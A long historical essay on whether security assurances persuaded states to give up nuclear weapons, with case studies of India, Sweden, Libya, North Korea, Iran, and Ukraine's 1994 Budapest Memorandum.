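India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not a decision to build weapons. Joshi, in a Wilson Center working paper based on Indian archives, disputes a claim that the government chose a full weapons programme in 1968. India tested a device in 1974, but Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* that it had no de facto arsenal until the late 1980s. He attributes the earlier restraint partly to the superpowers' implicit support against China, which made the bomb less urgent. When Soviet support waned and Rajiv Gandhi's diplomatic initiatives failed,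 India built the arsenal.

Kennedy's account fits the timing of India's arsenal better than that of its 1974 test, which India carried out while Soviet support was strong. Cost is a rival explanation for the long delay. Homi Sethna, a senior Indian nuclear scientist, estimated in 1966 that a credible deterrent would take 150 bombs. American officials put the extra running costs of making twenty a year at $100 million, not counting aircraft or missiles. Sethna also thought a small arsenal would be worse than none, because it would invite a pre-emptive Chinese attack.

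### Pakistan as a weaker test

Pakistan also abstained on Resolution 255, and American documents from 1975 and 1976 record its drive to catch up with India. This is weak evidence that threatened states did not trust collective promises, though the sequence fits that view. Pakistan stayed outside the NPT, so the promise of 1968 did not cover it. It had also joined two American-backed defence pacts in the 1950s, and neither saved it from losing its eastern half in the 1971 war with India, so the lesson it learned from that war was mostly about allies.

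### Sweden and the promise nobody made

Sweden came closer to a bomb than India did in the 1960s. Its defence research agency began studying nuclear weapons within weeks of Hiroshima and later planned for 100 tactical ones. A state-controlled company built heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium and could have supplied the plutonium. Jonter (2010) found in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that by 1968 the country could have produced weapons within a few years. It still lacked a plant to extract the plutonium, a secure supply of heavy water and a finished delivery system.

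Sweden's government never held a final vote on whether to build nuclear weapons. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first favoured a Swedish bomb, but his Social Democratic party split over it, and from 1956 he persuaded colleagues to postpone the decision. Parliament funded "protection research", which was officially a study of defence against nuclear attack but served as cover for some weapons design. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) reports that during the delay, public support for nuclear weapons fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69%.

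The United States influenced Sweden through trade as well as strategy. At the end of the 1950s it cut the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors. Buyers had to agree not to use the uranium for weapons, and bomb material is harder to get from the spent fuel of light-water reactors than from that of heavy-water reactors. Sweden concluded that heavy-water reactors were too expensive for civilian power when a cheaper design was available, so it gave up the technology its weapons plans depended on. The Swedish armed forces had meanwhile come to rely on American missiles, which gave the United States further leverage. By 1960 the United States firmly opposed a Swedish bomb.

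That same year, the US National Security Council decided that if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden, the United States should be ready to help defend it, acting with NATO or the UN. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. Swedish commanders still seem to have noticed a change in American attitudes, perhaps through the hints between officers that Jonter described to Knopf's workshop. They apparently concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden, which made it easier for the military and the Conservative Party to give up the idea of a Swedish bomb.

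Jonter told the workshop that this expectation was important but not decisive. The dates support him, since Erlander had private doubts by 1957, three years before the American decision. In 1961 Erlander told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, an argument that does not depend on American help. The officers had other reasons too. The army and navy feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. Sweden had also become a leading advocate of disarmament, so a Swedish bomb would have been embarrassing abroad. Jonter's summary of the causes in his 2019 article includes public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military nuclear aims, and American pressure, but not the umbrella. The umbrella probably reduced resistance to a decision that Erlander was already moving towards.

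### Whether expected help counts as an assurance

Knopf defines an assurance as an attempt to convince another state. By this definition, Sweden received an informal, deniable assurance if American officers dropped hints on purpose, but none if Swedish officers worked out for themselves what Washington would do. James Wirtz, who commented on Jonter's paper at the workshop, thought Sweden might not have needed a formal guarantee, because its location allowed it to assume that NATO would respond to a Soviet attack. Knopf reports that the workshop's participants disagreed about whether an assurance has to be in writing.

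Sweden's experience is evidence that expecting help can weaken the case for a bomb. It is not good evidence that promising help does, because Sweden's expectation rested on its location, which a government offering assurances cannot change.

Indian officials reasoned similarly. Jha told his government that if China attacked India in the near future, both superpowers would take the strongest possible action, "guarantee or no guarantee". French officials had told him the same. He also saw that a promise to help any country, at any time and in any circumstances, would have to use much weaker language. India was therefore bargaining for a general text that would add little to the help it already expected against a Chinese attack, its main concern.

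A guarantee might add little if leaders already expect help. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a bomb is worth 12 to a state that faces a 20% chance of severe attack and expects no help. If the state's leaders instead think help is 70% likely, and help would halve the threat, the bomb is worth 7.8. A guarantee that raised their confidence to 80% would lower that only to 7.2, still well above the cost of 5.

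A written promise could in principle be more useful over the long term, since Jha was confident only about the near future, while states joining the NPT would renounce nuclear weapons for decades. But he doubted that writing would help much, because a government that did not want to act could always find an excuse, however categorical its legal duty. This objection is broader than a complaint about Resolution 255's wording, and it would apply to many alliance treaties as well.

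India had pressed hardest for a collective promise but discounted the one it got. Bruno Tertrais's survey for the workshop likewise concluded that vague or multilateral promises of help make little difference. But Swedish officers trusted something vaguer than any UN resolution, so vagueness alone cannot be the reason. Both countries judged how likely help was by the interests of the state that would have to send it. Sweden had grounds for long-term confidence because a Soviet attack on it would also have threatened NATO's northern members. India could be sure of outside interest only while both superpowers were hostile to China.

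Sweden no longer relies on inferring that others would protect it. It joined NATO in 2024 and opened talks with France about nuclear deterrence in January 2026. *Sweden opens historic nuclear dialogue with France* (Barone 2026) attributes the talks to concern that NATO membership does not automatically guarantee nuclear protection if American commitments waver.

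## Promises not to attack Libya, North Korea and Iran

India and Sweden wanted protection against a third country, but Libya, North Korea and Iran had reason to fear the United States itself, which was also pressing them hardest to give up their nuclear programmes. A promise not to attack should be worth most in that situation because it comes from the source of the danger, but it is also hard to believe when the same government is threatening sanctions or war.

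### Why a threat depends on a promise

In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they think that stopping will save them. When Knopf wrote in 2010, he knew of no study of how often deterrence had failed because the target did not believe that stopping would save it. Scholars had treated the point as a matter of logic. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) examined the closely related question of why states so often defy threats they believe, using attempts to make governments stop or reverse nuclear programmes as his cases.

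Pauly uses the term "coercive assurance" for a promise not to punish a state if it complies. Moving troops, passing sanctions laws and recruiting partners make a government's threats more believable but tend to make this promise less believable, a trade-off he calls the assurance dilemma. A very strong state can threaten a weak one convincingly, but the weak state can do little if the strong one punishes it even after it complies.

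A simple formula shows why the trade-off matters. A government under threat should comply when

(t − a) × P > V

where

- t is the chance of punishment if it defies
- a is the chance of punishment even if it complies
- P is the harm that the punishment would do
- V is the value it places on what it would have to give up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P = 100 and V = 30. If t is 50% and a is 10%, the left-hand side is 40 and the government complies. If the other side then masses troops on the border, t rises to 80%, but a rises to 60% because the troops also look like preparation for an invasion. The left-hand side falls to 20, and the government defies the threat even though it finds it more believable. If the troops also double the harm the government expects, the left-hand side returns to 40 and it complies. Pauly likewise says that targets will accept a larger risk of betrayal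 to escape a more severe punishment, but will not comply if they expect the punishment either way.

A target may fear betrayal for several reasons. The other side may have already decided on war and be negotiating for show. It may have attached one set of sanctions to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. It may not control everyone who can punish the target, such as a legislature or an ally with its own air force. And a confession may reveal more than the other side knew and provoke new demands. For the last three problems, Pauly proposes, respectively, tying each demand to its own punishment, restraining or excluding potential spoilers, and privately showing the target how much its opponents already know.

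Unlike a security assurance, a coercive assurance can cover any punishment, including sanctions, and applies only if the target complies. Pauly's book does not cover plain promises to do no harm. If sanctions relief persuaded a government, the case would therefore support his theory without showing that a promise not to attack had any effect.

Pauly counts 21 attempts to reverse a nuclear programme by threatening sanctions or force, of which 15 (71%) won some concession. That is about twice the average success rate of 35% for coercion in general. The count is generous because it includes partial and temporary concessions, and his list gives end dates for four of the 15. His evidence for his theory comes from detailed histories of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, not from this success rate.

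South Africa and Iraq mostly show what happens when the assurance is missing. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders thought signing the NPT would bring them no relief, because other governments would keep up sanctions over apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to keep the nuclear issue separate from apartheid until Congress passed a broad anti-apartheid sanctions law. Iraq destroyed its illicit weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but disclosed only what it thought inspectors already knew. Saddam Hussein came to believe the sanctions would never end, and told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. By March 2003, President George W. Bush was saying privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country.

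Recordings of Saddam's meetings make Iraq unusually good evidence of what a target believed, but weaker evidence that a better promise would have worked. Pauly concedes that after Congress passed a law in 1998 signalling support for regime change, the United States may no longer have been using sanctions to change Iraq's behaviour.

### What Libya was told about regime change

Until 1998 the United States wanted Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, out of power. American aircraft had bombed one of his homes in 1986, and Libyan agents had destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988, killing the 259 people on board. According to Pauly, Libya tried to offer up its nuclear weapons programme before the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992, but got a cool response. No promise could have helped at that stage, because Gaddafi could not meet a demand for his own removal.

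In August 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands on Libya. Libya could end the UN sanctions by handing over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, while the lifting of American sanctions would depend on its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Libya began secret talks with American and British officials the next month. By then the United States had dropped regime change as a goal, although it kept the threat in reserve.

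The promises that followed were informal. William Burns, who led the American side in 2001, recalls telling the Libyans that his government had "no interest in regime change". When a new round of talks opened in the spring of 2003, the Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other guarantees, but the Americans and British replied that Libya had to give up its weapons first. Gaddafi did receive letters from Tony Blair, the British prime minister, and President Bush. On 17 December 2003 Blair told him by telephone that both governments would respond positively if he was explicit about his programmes and his decision to end them. Two days later Libya announced that it would give up the programmes.

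Wyn Bowen, who presented the Libyan case at the 2009 workshop, concluded that the American promise not to seek regime change was essential. Knopf reports that Bowen also gave weight to a British promise of help. But Britain didn't put its commitments in writing until June 2006, two and a half years after Libya's decision, and Pauly says the United States never did. So if a promise influenced Libya in 2003, it was either a spoken one or a better one that Libya expected later.

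Spoken assurances were not enough to stop Libya's nuclear program either. In late 2001 or early 2002, around the time that Burns was denying any interest in regime change, Libya paid between $100 million and $200 million for a uranium-enrichment plant with ten thousand centrifuges from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Formal promises had also been insufficient. In April 1995 the nuclear powers addressed their declarations to a group of states that included Libya, as a member of the NPT, and that same year Libya decided to revive its nuclear work.

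Pauly thinks that American and British conduct made the difference in 2003. In October officials from the two countries intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They told the Libyans within days but kept the seizure secret from the public. A month later they handed over a recording of Khan discussing enrichment with the head of the Libyan programme. Each disclosure led to new Libyan admissions. Gaddafi's son Seif al-Islam said afterwards that the discretion had reassured his father, who had suspected a trap. To provide this reassurance, the two governments gave up a public triumph and put their informants inside Khan's network at risk. A government that only wanted a pretext for war would have published the evidence. This conduct therefore comes closer than any declaration to the kind of signal Kydd's theory calls for, one that an aggressor would be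 unwilling to send.

### Other explanations for Libya's decision

In *Who “Won” Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock describe a sharp debate over whether force or diplomacy deserves the credit, and ask what part Libya's politics and economy played. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein.

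Saddam's capture cannot explain Gaddafi's decision, because Libyan officials had already admitted that they wanted nuclear weapons and handed over a warhead design during an inspection visit on 1–12 December. When Gaddafi saw the capture, he hesitated and suggested a delay, and Blair had to telephone him. The effect of the war as a whole is harder to rule out. Seif al-Islam had approached British intelligence in early 2003, and talks opened in March, before the invasion but when war was plainly likely. Pauly concludes that the war made Gaddafi more willing to gamble on a deal, even though it also made him more afraid of being cheated.

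Sanctions gave Gaddafi a reason to want a deal. Libya was pumping about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, its equipment was rusting, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. Bowen, in a passage that Pauly quotes, says the Libyans most wanted an end to American sanctions and renewed relations with Washington. This fits with his view that the promise about regime change was essential, because the economic benefits would have been of little use to Gaddafi if the Americans then overthrew him.

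Libya also had little to give up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, describes the programme as more of a plan than a programme. In 2002 Libya had one working group of nine centrifuges, which it had tested without uranium. Pauly replies that Gaddafi had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that Libyan leaders thought they were only a few years from a bomb. Even so, a bomb several years away could not have protected Gaddafi from an attack in 2003. Libya is therefore an easy case for a promise not to attack, because Gaddafi had to give up only the hope of future protection, not a working deterrent.

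Libya probably would not have made the deal without some belief that the United States would leave Gaddafi in power. He repeatedly raised his fear in private that it would not, up to the last days of the talks. But most of the testimony comes from American and British participants, who had reason to praise their own diplomacy. Nobody knows what became of Libya's government records after the 2011 war, in which American and British aircraft helped topple Gaddafi.

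### Two promises to North Korea

The United States made North Korea two promises. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it promised to provide "formal assurances" against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. It also offered heavy fuel oil and arranged for two power reactors. In the Joint Statement of September 2005, issued after talks among six countries, it affirmed that it had "no intention to attack or invade" North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons.

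After the 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and international inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The arrangement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In the 2005 statement, it committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programmes. A little over a year later, it tested its first nuclear device. It shut down Yongbyon again in 2007 in exchange for fuel oil, then left the talks and tested a second device in 2009.

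The 2005 promise to North Korea was broader than the 1994 one because it also covered conventional attack, yet North Korea showed less restraint after it. The wording of the promise evidently did not decide the outcome. North Korea's position had also changed. In 1994 it had to stop producing plutonium, but by 2005 it had declared that it had nuclear weapons and would have had to give them up.

North Korea may never have believed the promises. John Park, who presented the case at the workshop, noted that North Korea had already lost earlier promises of protection from the Soviet Union and China. In Knopf's summary, Park said the country then saw a greater American threat after President Bush named it as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. In September 2005, in the same week as the Joint Statement, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities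 there froze the funds. North Korea could easily have seen this as punishment despite its compliance.

Pauly finds the same difficulty in later negotiations with North Korea. Its officials had reason to wonder whether the United States would replace nuclear sanctions with sanctions over missiles or human rights, and Congress was unlikely to approve much relief. When a UN committee condemned the country's human rights record in November 2018, its foreign ministry warned that such pressure would permanently block denuclearisation. Pauly discusses North Korea only in his conclusion, without the archives and interviews that support his other cases, so this part of the book applies his theory more than it tests it.

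The other reading is that North Korea never wanted a promise not to attack, or that such a promise was only a small part of what it wanted. Both deals to shut down Yongbyon included fuel oil, and the first also offered the prospect of reactors and diplomatic relations. Park concluded that only a larger package had any chance of success. The secret enrichment work also supports this reading, if it means the leadership intended to have a bomb whatever the United States said.

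However, North Korea may have done the secret work because it was set on getting the bomb, or because it was willing to trade the bomb away but doubted that the United States would keep its side of the deal. Telling which would require seeing how it responded to a promise it found credible, and such a promise is hard to make because an American president can do little to bind a successor. In either case, a promise not to attack would not have been enough by itself. The eight-year freeze shows that a package containing such a promise could hold back part of the programme, but not how much the promise contributed.

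### Why promises to the South undercut promises to the North

The United States also has a treaty commitment to defend South Korea. Park and Scott Snyder, who presented the South Korean case, told the workshop that American promises to the South can work against promises to the North.

South Korea has often doubted its ally, the United States. It began exploring a bomb after President Nixon announced the Guam Doctrine, under which Asian allies were to take on more of their own defence, and the United States used both pressure and reassurance to stop it. According to Knopf, Snyder found that Washington has had to renew its assurances repeatedly since then. Such reassurance usually involves visible troops, weapons and joint exercises. The forces that would defend the South could also take part in an attack on the North, and North Korea cannot tell which purpose they serve by looking at them.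 If the United States reduces these forces to calm the North, it alarms the South, which might then reconsider a bomb.

The wording also conflicts, as Tertrais noted in his survey, because a nuclear umbrella implies a readiness to use nuclear weapons, which a negative assurance rules out. Taken literally, the 1994 formula's promise not to use nuclear weapons against North Korea would rule out a nuclear response even if the North invaded with conventional forces. The 2005 formula largely avoids this problem, since a state can promise not to attack first and still promise to defend its ally. Better drafting can therefore remove the contradiction on paper, but it does not change the military forces involved.

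The United States and South Korea also have to want to reassure North Korea at the same time, and they rarely have. Jungsoo Kim, a South Korean air force officer, told the workshop that the Bush administration gave little support to the South's "Sunshine Policy" of engagement with the North. By the time Washington became interested in reassuring North Korea, late in Bush's second term, South Korea had elected a conservative president who was not interested. Christopher Twomey, who commented on the papers, suggested that moving American troops back from the border might have as much effect as a formal declaration. Such a move would involve some sacrifice, as a believable signal must, but South Korea would bear much of it.

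American bases and arms sales in the Gulf are meant to protect the Arab monarchies from Iran, but Michael Kraig of the Stanley Foundation told the workshop that this help made Iran feel less secure.

### Iran, 2003 to 2006: restraint without a promise

James Walsh, who studied Iran for the workshop, found that security assurances had little effect there. Under the Shah, Iran did not consider its allies' commitments credible. The Islamic Republic, which replaced him in 1979, was offered few assurances. According to Knopf, Walsh also doubted that such offers would have worked, because he thought Iran's leaders worried less about invasion than about an uprising at home and saw the nuclear programme as a matter of national pride.

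Iran's largest early concession supports him in one respect, since no American promise preceded it. In about 2000, Iran's leaders approved a plan to build five nuclear warheads. In late 2003, with American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, they closed the organisation responsible, suspended uranium enrichment and accepted tougher inspections. Pauly concedes that his theory cannot explain this. By the formula above, the threatened harm was so large that Iran made concessions despite having little reason to trust the Americans. But documents that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 show that Iran split the research into open and hidden parts and continued some of it.

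Iran also appears to have sought a promise that year. A letter that reached Washington through Switzerland and through Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, offered talks on the nuclear programme and regional security. Its first request was that the United States stop supporting "change of the political system by direct interference from outside". The Bush administration did not reply. Pauly cautions that the letter is evidence only if it was sincere. If it was, it partly supports Walsh, because the request concerned the regime's survival more than military attack, and a promise not to use nuclear weapons would not have met it.

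France, Germany and Britain negotiated with Iran from 2003 to 2005 without the United States. They could offer trade but could not promise that the United States would not attack. Iran's representative at the agency complained that cooperation had brought only more pressure, but such speeches are poor evidence of what a government believes, since it has every reason to blame its opponents. The American position is on record. When the United States joined a new offer in 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that "security assurances are not on the table". Walsh's finding therefore mostly concerns cases where no promise was made, and it cannot show how Iran would have responded to a serious one.

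A friendlier tone did not bring a deal either. In 2009 President Barack Obama recorded a message for the Iranian new year, wrote twice to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and put new sanctions on hold. His adviser Colin Kahl said one aim was to persuade Iran that Obama was not seeking regime change. Khamenei answered the first letter but ignored the proposal for direct talks, and Iran kept enriching uranium.

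### What the 2015 deal promised

Iran did make large concessions in July 2015, in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, limit enrichment to 3.67%, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and accept intrusive inspections. In return, the other parties mainly promised to lift the economic sanctions related to its nuclear programme.

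Pauly shows that the Iranian negotiators worked hard to make that promise of sanctions relief reliable. They wanted lists of the firms and banks that would benefit, and an explanation of how relief would work. The text made it a violation to bring back the same sanctions on other grounds, such as terrorism. Earlier UN resolutions had punished Iran for missiles and nuclear work together, and Iran refused to settle until the parties had agreed on a new resolution that separated the two. This was the last part of the deal that the parties agreed on.

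The Obama administration also tried to show that it controlled whether Iran would be punished. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could cancel the deal with the stroke of a pen. The administration then negotiated a law under which Congress could block the deal only by voting to disapprove it, and the president could veto such a vote. The Senate passed the law 98 to 1. To discourage an Israeli air strike, American officials refused to give Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it would have needed, and showed it that the United States could carry out the strike itself.

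Secret talks with Iran opened in the summer of 2012, as the danger of an Israeli strike was receding. Pauly finds this timing suggestive, because if threats alone had driven Iran, it should have come forward when that danger was greatest. But the timing fits economic pressure at least as well. The European Union imposed an oil embargo the same year and cut Iranian banks off from the main international payment network, and Iran's economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014.

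Iran also asked for a promise not to attack. Jake Sullivan, one of the American negotiators, told Pauly that the Iranians wanted one from the United States, and that he believed they wanted wording that would cover Israel too. The agreement contained no such promise, so it did not forbid the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Iran accepted the agreement's limits anyway, so its restraint did not depend on a promise. A promise might still have secured deeper or longer-lasting limits, but neither side tested that.

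The dates don't fit well with two other popular explanations for the deal. The first is the election of Hassan Rouhani, a moderate, as Iran's president in June 2013. He sped up the talks, but the secret channel was already a year old. The second is that the United States agreed to let Iran keep a small enrichment programme. This was certainly important to Iran, but the outline of the concession had been visible since 2006, and Iran kept defying sanctions for years afterwards. Pauly's account of American motives and tactics rests largely on interviews with the officials who made the deal, and he has little direct evidence of how Iran's leaders interpreted American signals.

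In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored the sanctions. Pauly treats what followed as close to a natural experiment. When Iran made its concessions in 2013–15, its oil exports had fallen to just over one million barrels a day. By 2020 they were below half a million, yet this time Iran expanded its nuclear work. The economic pressure was at least as great, but Iran had much less reason to think that concessions would end it. However, Trump's officials had also issued twelve demands that went far beyond the nuclear programme, and Iran might have rejected those even if it had fully trusted the promise of sanctions relief.

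## Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil, unlike Libya and Iran, which gave up parts of programmes that had never produced a bomb. On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom gave the three states matching security assurances in Budapest. By the end of 1996, the three states had sent all the warheads to Russia.

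The talks are unusually well documented. The National Security Archive (2019), an American research group, has published government papers on them from Washington, Moscow and Kyiv. Many of the Ukrainian papers come from the historian Mariana Budjeryn, whose archival research makes it possible to compare what Ukraine asked for with what it got.

### What the three states inherited

The figures in the table come from Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, an account by an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations.

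| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | 176 in silos, able to carry 1,240 warheads | 104 in silos, with up to ten warheads each | 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each |
| Strategic bombers | 44 | About 40 | None |
| Joined the NPT | December 1994, after a vote in November | February 1994 | Summer 1993 |
| Received the Budapest assurances | December 1994 | December 1994 | December 1994 |

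Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads in all, more than Britain, France and China combined, and about 2,500 tactical ones.

None of the three governments could fire these weapons. The command lines ran straight from the units to Moscow, and before independence the republics' leaders did not fully know what was on their territory, as Budjeryn explained in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022). In March 1992, Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the transfer of tactical warheads to Russia, but the Russian military had moved the last of them by 6 May. Kravchuk, who was visiting Washington, learned of it from journalists.

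Given time, Ukraine could probably have taken control of the strategic weapons. In the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, a summary of a 2019 conference, Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn conclude that Ukraine had the scientists and industry to fill the gaps in its capabilities fairly quickly. By mid-1993, many missile units in Ukraine, including some with physical custody of warheads, had taken Ukrainian military oaths.

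Control of the weapons would not have immediately given Ukraine a useful deterrent. The Soviet Union had built the missiles to reach the United States, with ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, and Budjeryn doubts they could have threatened much in Russia closer than Vladivostok. Ukraine had no warhead plant and depended on Russian manufacturers to keep the existing warheads safe.

This affects how much a promise had to offer. In the earlier invented example, a state with a 20% chance of severe attack builds the bomb because it removes 60% of that risk. If the bomb removed only 20% of the risk, it would be worth 4, less than its cost of 5, and the state would forgo it even without a promise. Ukraine may have been in that position in 1992. It had reason to fear Russia, but its weapons could have done little about that for some years, and trying to seize them might have provoked the attack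 it feared.

### A renunciation that came before any promise

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament declared that the country wanted to become a neutral state free of nuclear weapons. Budjeryn calls the move "completely voluntary" and gives two reasons for it. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear and against the Moscow institutions that had built the reactor and covered up the accident. The drafters also thought that Ukraine could not become independent while its territory was part of the Soviet military machine.

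A promise therefore cannot explain Ukraine's first decision. It could only have affected whether, when and on what terms Ukraine carried out that decision after independence, when it could use the weapons to bargain.

Ukraine's leaders then claimed that their country, as a successor to the Soviet Union, had as much right to the weapons as Russia and should be compensated for giving them up. Many in the West took this as a sign that Ukraine meant to become a nuclear power. Budjeryn found from Ukrainian records that only a few marginal politicians wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent. She thinks a major purpose of the claim was to make relations with Russia more equal.

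The United States had insisted since the autumn of 1991 that the Soviet Union should have only one nuclear successor. It also had reason to hurry, because Russia refused to let START I, the 1991 treaty on cutting strategic weapons, enter into force until Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states.

### Bargaining over the promise, 1992–93

In May 1992 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to give up their Soviet nuclear weapons in the Lisbon Protocol, which also made them parties to START I. George Bogden, a researcher who has studied newly opened American and British records, described the preceding argument over security guarantees in an article for Persuasion. Ukraine had proposed a guarantee comparable to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. James Baker, the American secretary of state, refused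 because he feared that the other post-Soviet states would want the same. His adviser James Timbie told the Ukrainians that they would have to settle for a negative assurance, which they would get once they had joined the NPT.

By the end of 1992 the promise had largely taken its final shape. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Joint US-Russia Statement Regarding Security Guarantees/Assurances for Ukraine* (1992), dated 10 December, would commit the United States and Russia to uphold Ukraine's independence and borders, to use neither force nor economic pressure against it, and to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it. It also repeats their existing promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT.

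A month later Borys Tarasiuk, Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, brought home a letter from President George H. W. Bush summarising what the United States would promise after Ukraine disarmed. The letter was less than the immediate, binding guarantee Tarasiuk had sought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Wins U.S. Security Pledge, Official Says* (1993). But he said he was satisfied and that it would overcome parliament's fear of Russian aggression.

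Ukraine most needed a promise from Russia, and Russia was slow to give a clear one. In a draft held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Russia offered to respect Ukraine's borders only "within the framework of" the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of most former Soviet republics. Ukraine could have lost that promise if it left the Commonwealth. According to a confidential message in British files (NonPro Archive, *Page 14 from DEFE 70-2838*, 2023), the Americans were pressing Moscow for a text, and a Russian official had still not shown one to the British despite "heavy pressure".

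In June 1993 Ukraine's foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, told Kravchuk that all five nuclear-weapon states had given Ukraine political promises, but that members of parliament increasingly wanted a binding document (*Letter from Foreign Minister A. Zlenko to President L. Kravchuk*, 1993). He enclosed a draft treaty, the *Treaty on the Guarantees of the National Security of Ukraine* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1993).

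The draft treaty would have set out how the parties would respond if the promises were broken. If a nuclear-weapon state violated Ukraine's borders or used force or economic coercion against it, the permanent members of the Security Council would jointly take "necessary measures" to stop it. Any party could call immediate consultations to agree on help for Ukraine and sanctions against the state responsible. In return, Ukraine would destroy the warheads within seven years of joining the NPT. The other parties would recognise Ukraine's ownership of the warheads' components.

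Ukraine's draft did not oblige any state to fight for Ukraine. This fits Budjeryn's view that its negotiators wanted something closer to guaranteed neutrality than to NATO membership. The draft also relied on joint action by a group of states that included Russia, the most likely violator, a weakness Indian officials would have recognised from 1968.

Ukrainian diplomats bargained for a year over who would give the security assurance, what form it would take and what would follow a breach, which suggests that their government took it seriously. But the same draft treaty also covered ownership of the warheads, so it is equally good evidence that they cared about compensation and status.

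The United States refused to sign anything binding. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the 2019 conference, Timbie said Washington was wary of any new security commitment. In 1994, diplomats gave reporters more specific reasons: the West had refused guarantees to Poland and Hungary, and a special offer to Ukraine would have looked like giving in to nuclear blackmail.

### From a conditional vote to Budapest

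In September 1993 Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, met at Massandra in Crimea and seemed to settle the transfer of the warheads. The deal collapsed almost at once because Kravchuk's government split over dividing and basing the Black Sea Fleet. Sherman Garnett, who had handled the region at the Pentagon, wrote in *Ukraine's Decision to Join the NPT* (1995) that he thought the episode persuaded Kravchuk to bring the United States into the talks.

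American policy had begun to change that spring. Before then, in Garnett's words, it had been "absolutely right on nuclear issues and absolutely wrong on everything else". The Clinton administration now added talks on defence, economic reform and aid, because its officials had concluded that Ukraine would not disarm without getting something in return.

The Ukrainian parliament ratified START I in November 1993 but attached conditions so severe that, according to Garnett, they threatened to stall disarmament. Tarasiuk had expected Bush's letter to satisfy the legislators, but ten months later it had not.

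The breakthrough came on 14 January 1994, when Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to transfer all the strategic warheads to Russia in return for security assurances, fuel rods for its power stations equal in value to the uranium in the warheads, and American money for dismantling missiles, silos and bombers. Pifer adds that the negotiators kept some commitments private. In the text, Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), the three presidents welcomed the fact that Ukraine had already started to remove warheads from its missiles.

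Leonid Kuchma, who defeated Kravchuk in that summer's presidential election, complained about the assurances and the aid but kept to the agreement. On 16 November 1994 parliament voted by 301 to 8 to join the NPT. The margin surprised many observers, who had expected new conditions or a rejection. Garnett later thought the result followed from the January agreement, which was working and was clearly the best Ukraine could expect.

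On 5 December in Budapest, Kuchma handed over Ukraine's instrument of accession, and he, Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, signed the memorandum containing the assurances. Ukraine completed its legal renunciation of nuclear weapons only when it received the written assurances. France and China gave separate assurances. Ukraine had sent its last warhead to Russia by 1 June 1996.

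### "Assurances" in English, "guarantees" in Ukrainian

The English title of the Budapest Memorandum refers to "security assurances". The Ukrainian and Russian titles use a word that means "guarantees", as the Ukrainian news outlet NV's *How Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons* points out. American officials insisted on "assurances" in English because they associated "guarantee" with the commitment to defend NATO allies. American negotiators also stated for the record that "guarantee" in the other two languages should be understood to mean "assurance" in the English sense.

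Bogden thinks the agreement depended on several tricks, including the translation. The translation probably did not fool the Ukrainian negotiators, who had asked for more and been refused many times. Budjeryn says they knew very well that they had not got what they sought. The French president, François Mitterrand, also warned his Ukrainian counterpart, "Don't believe them, they will cheat you".

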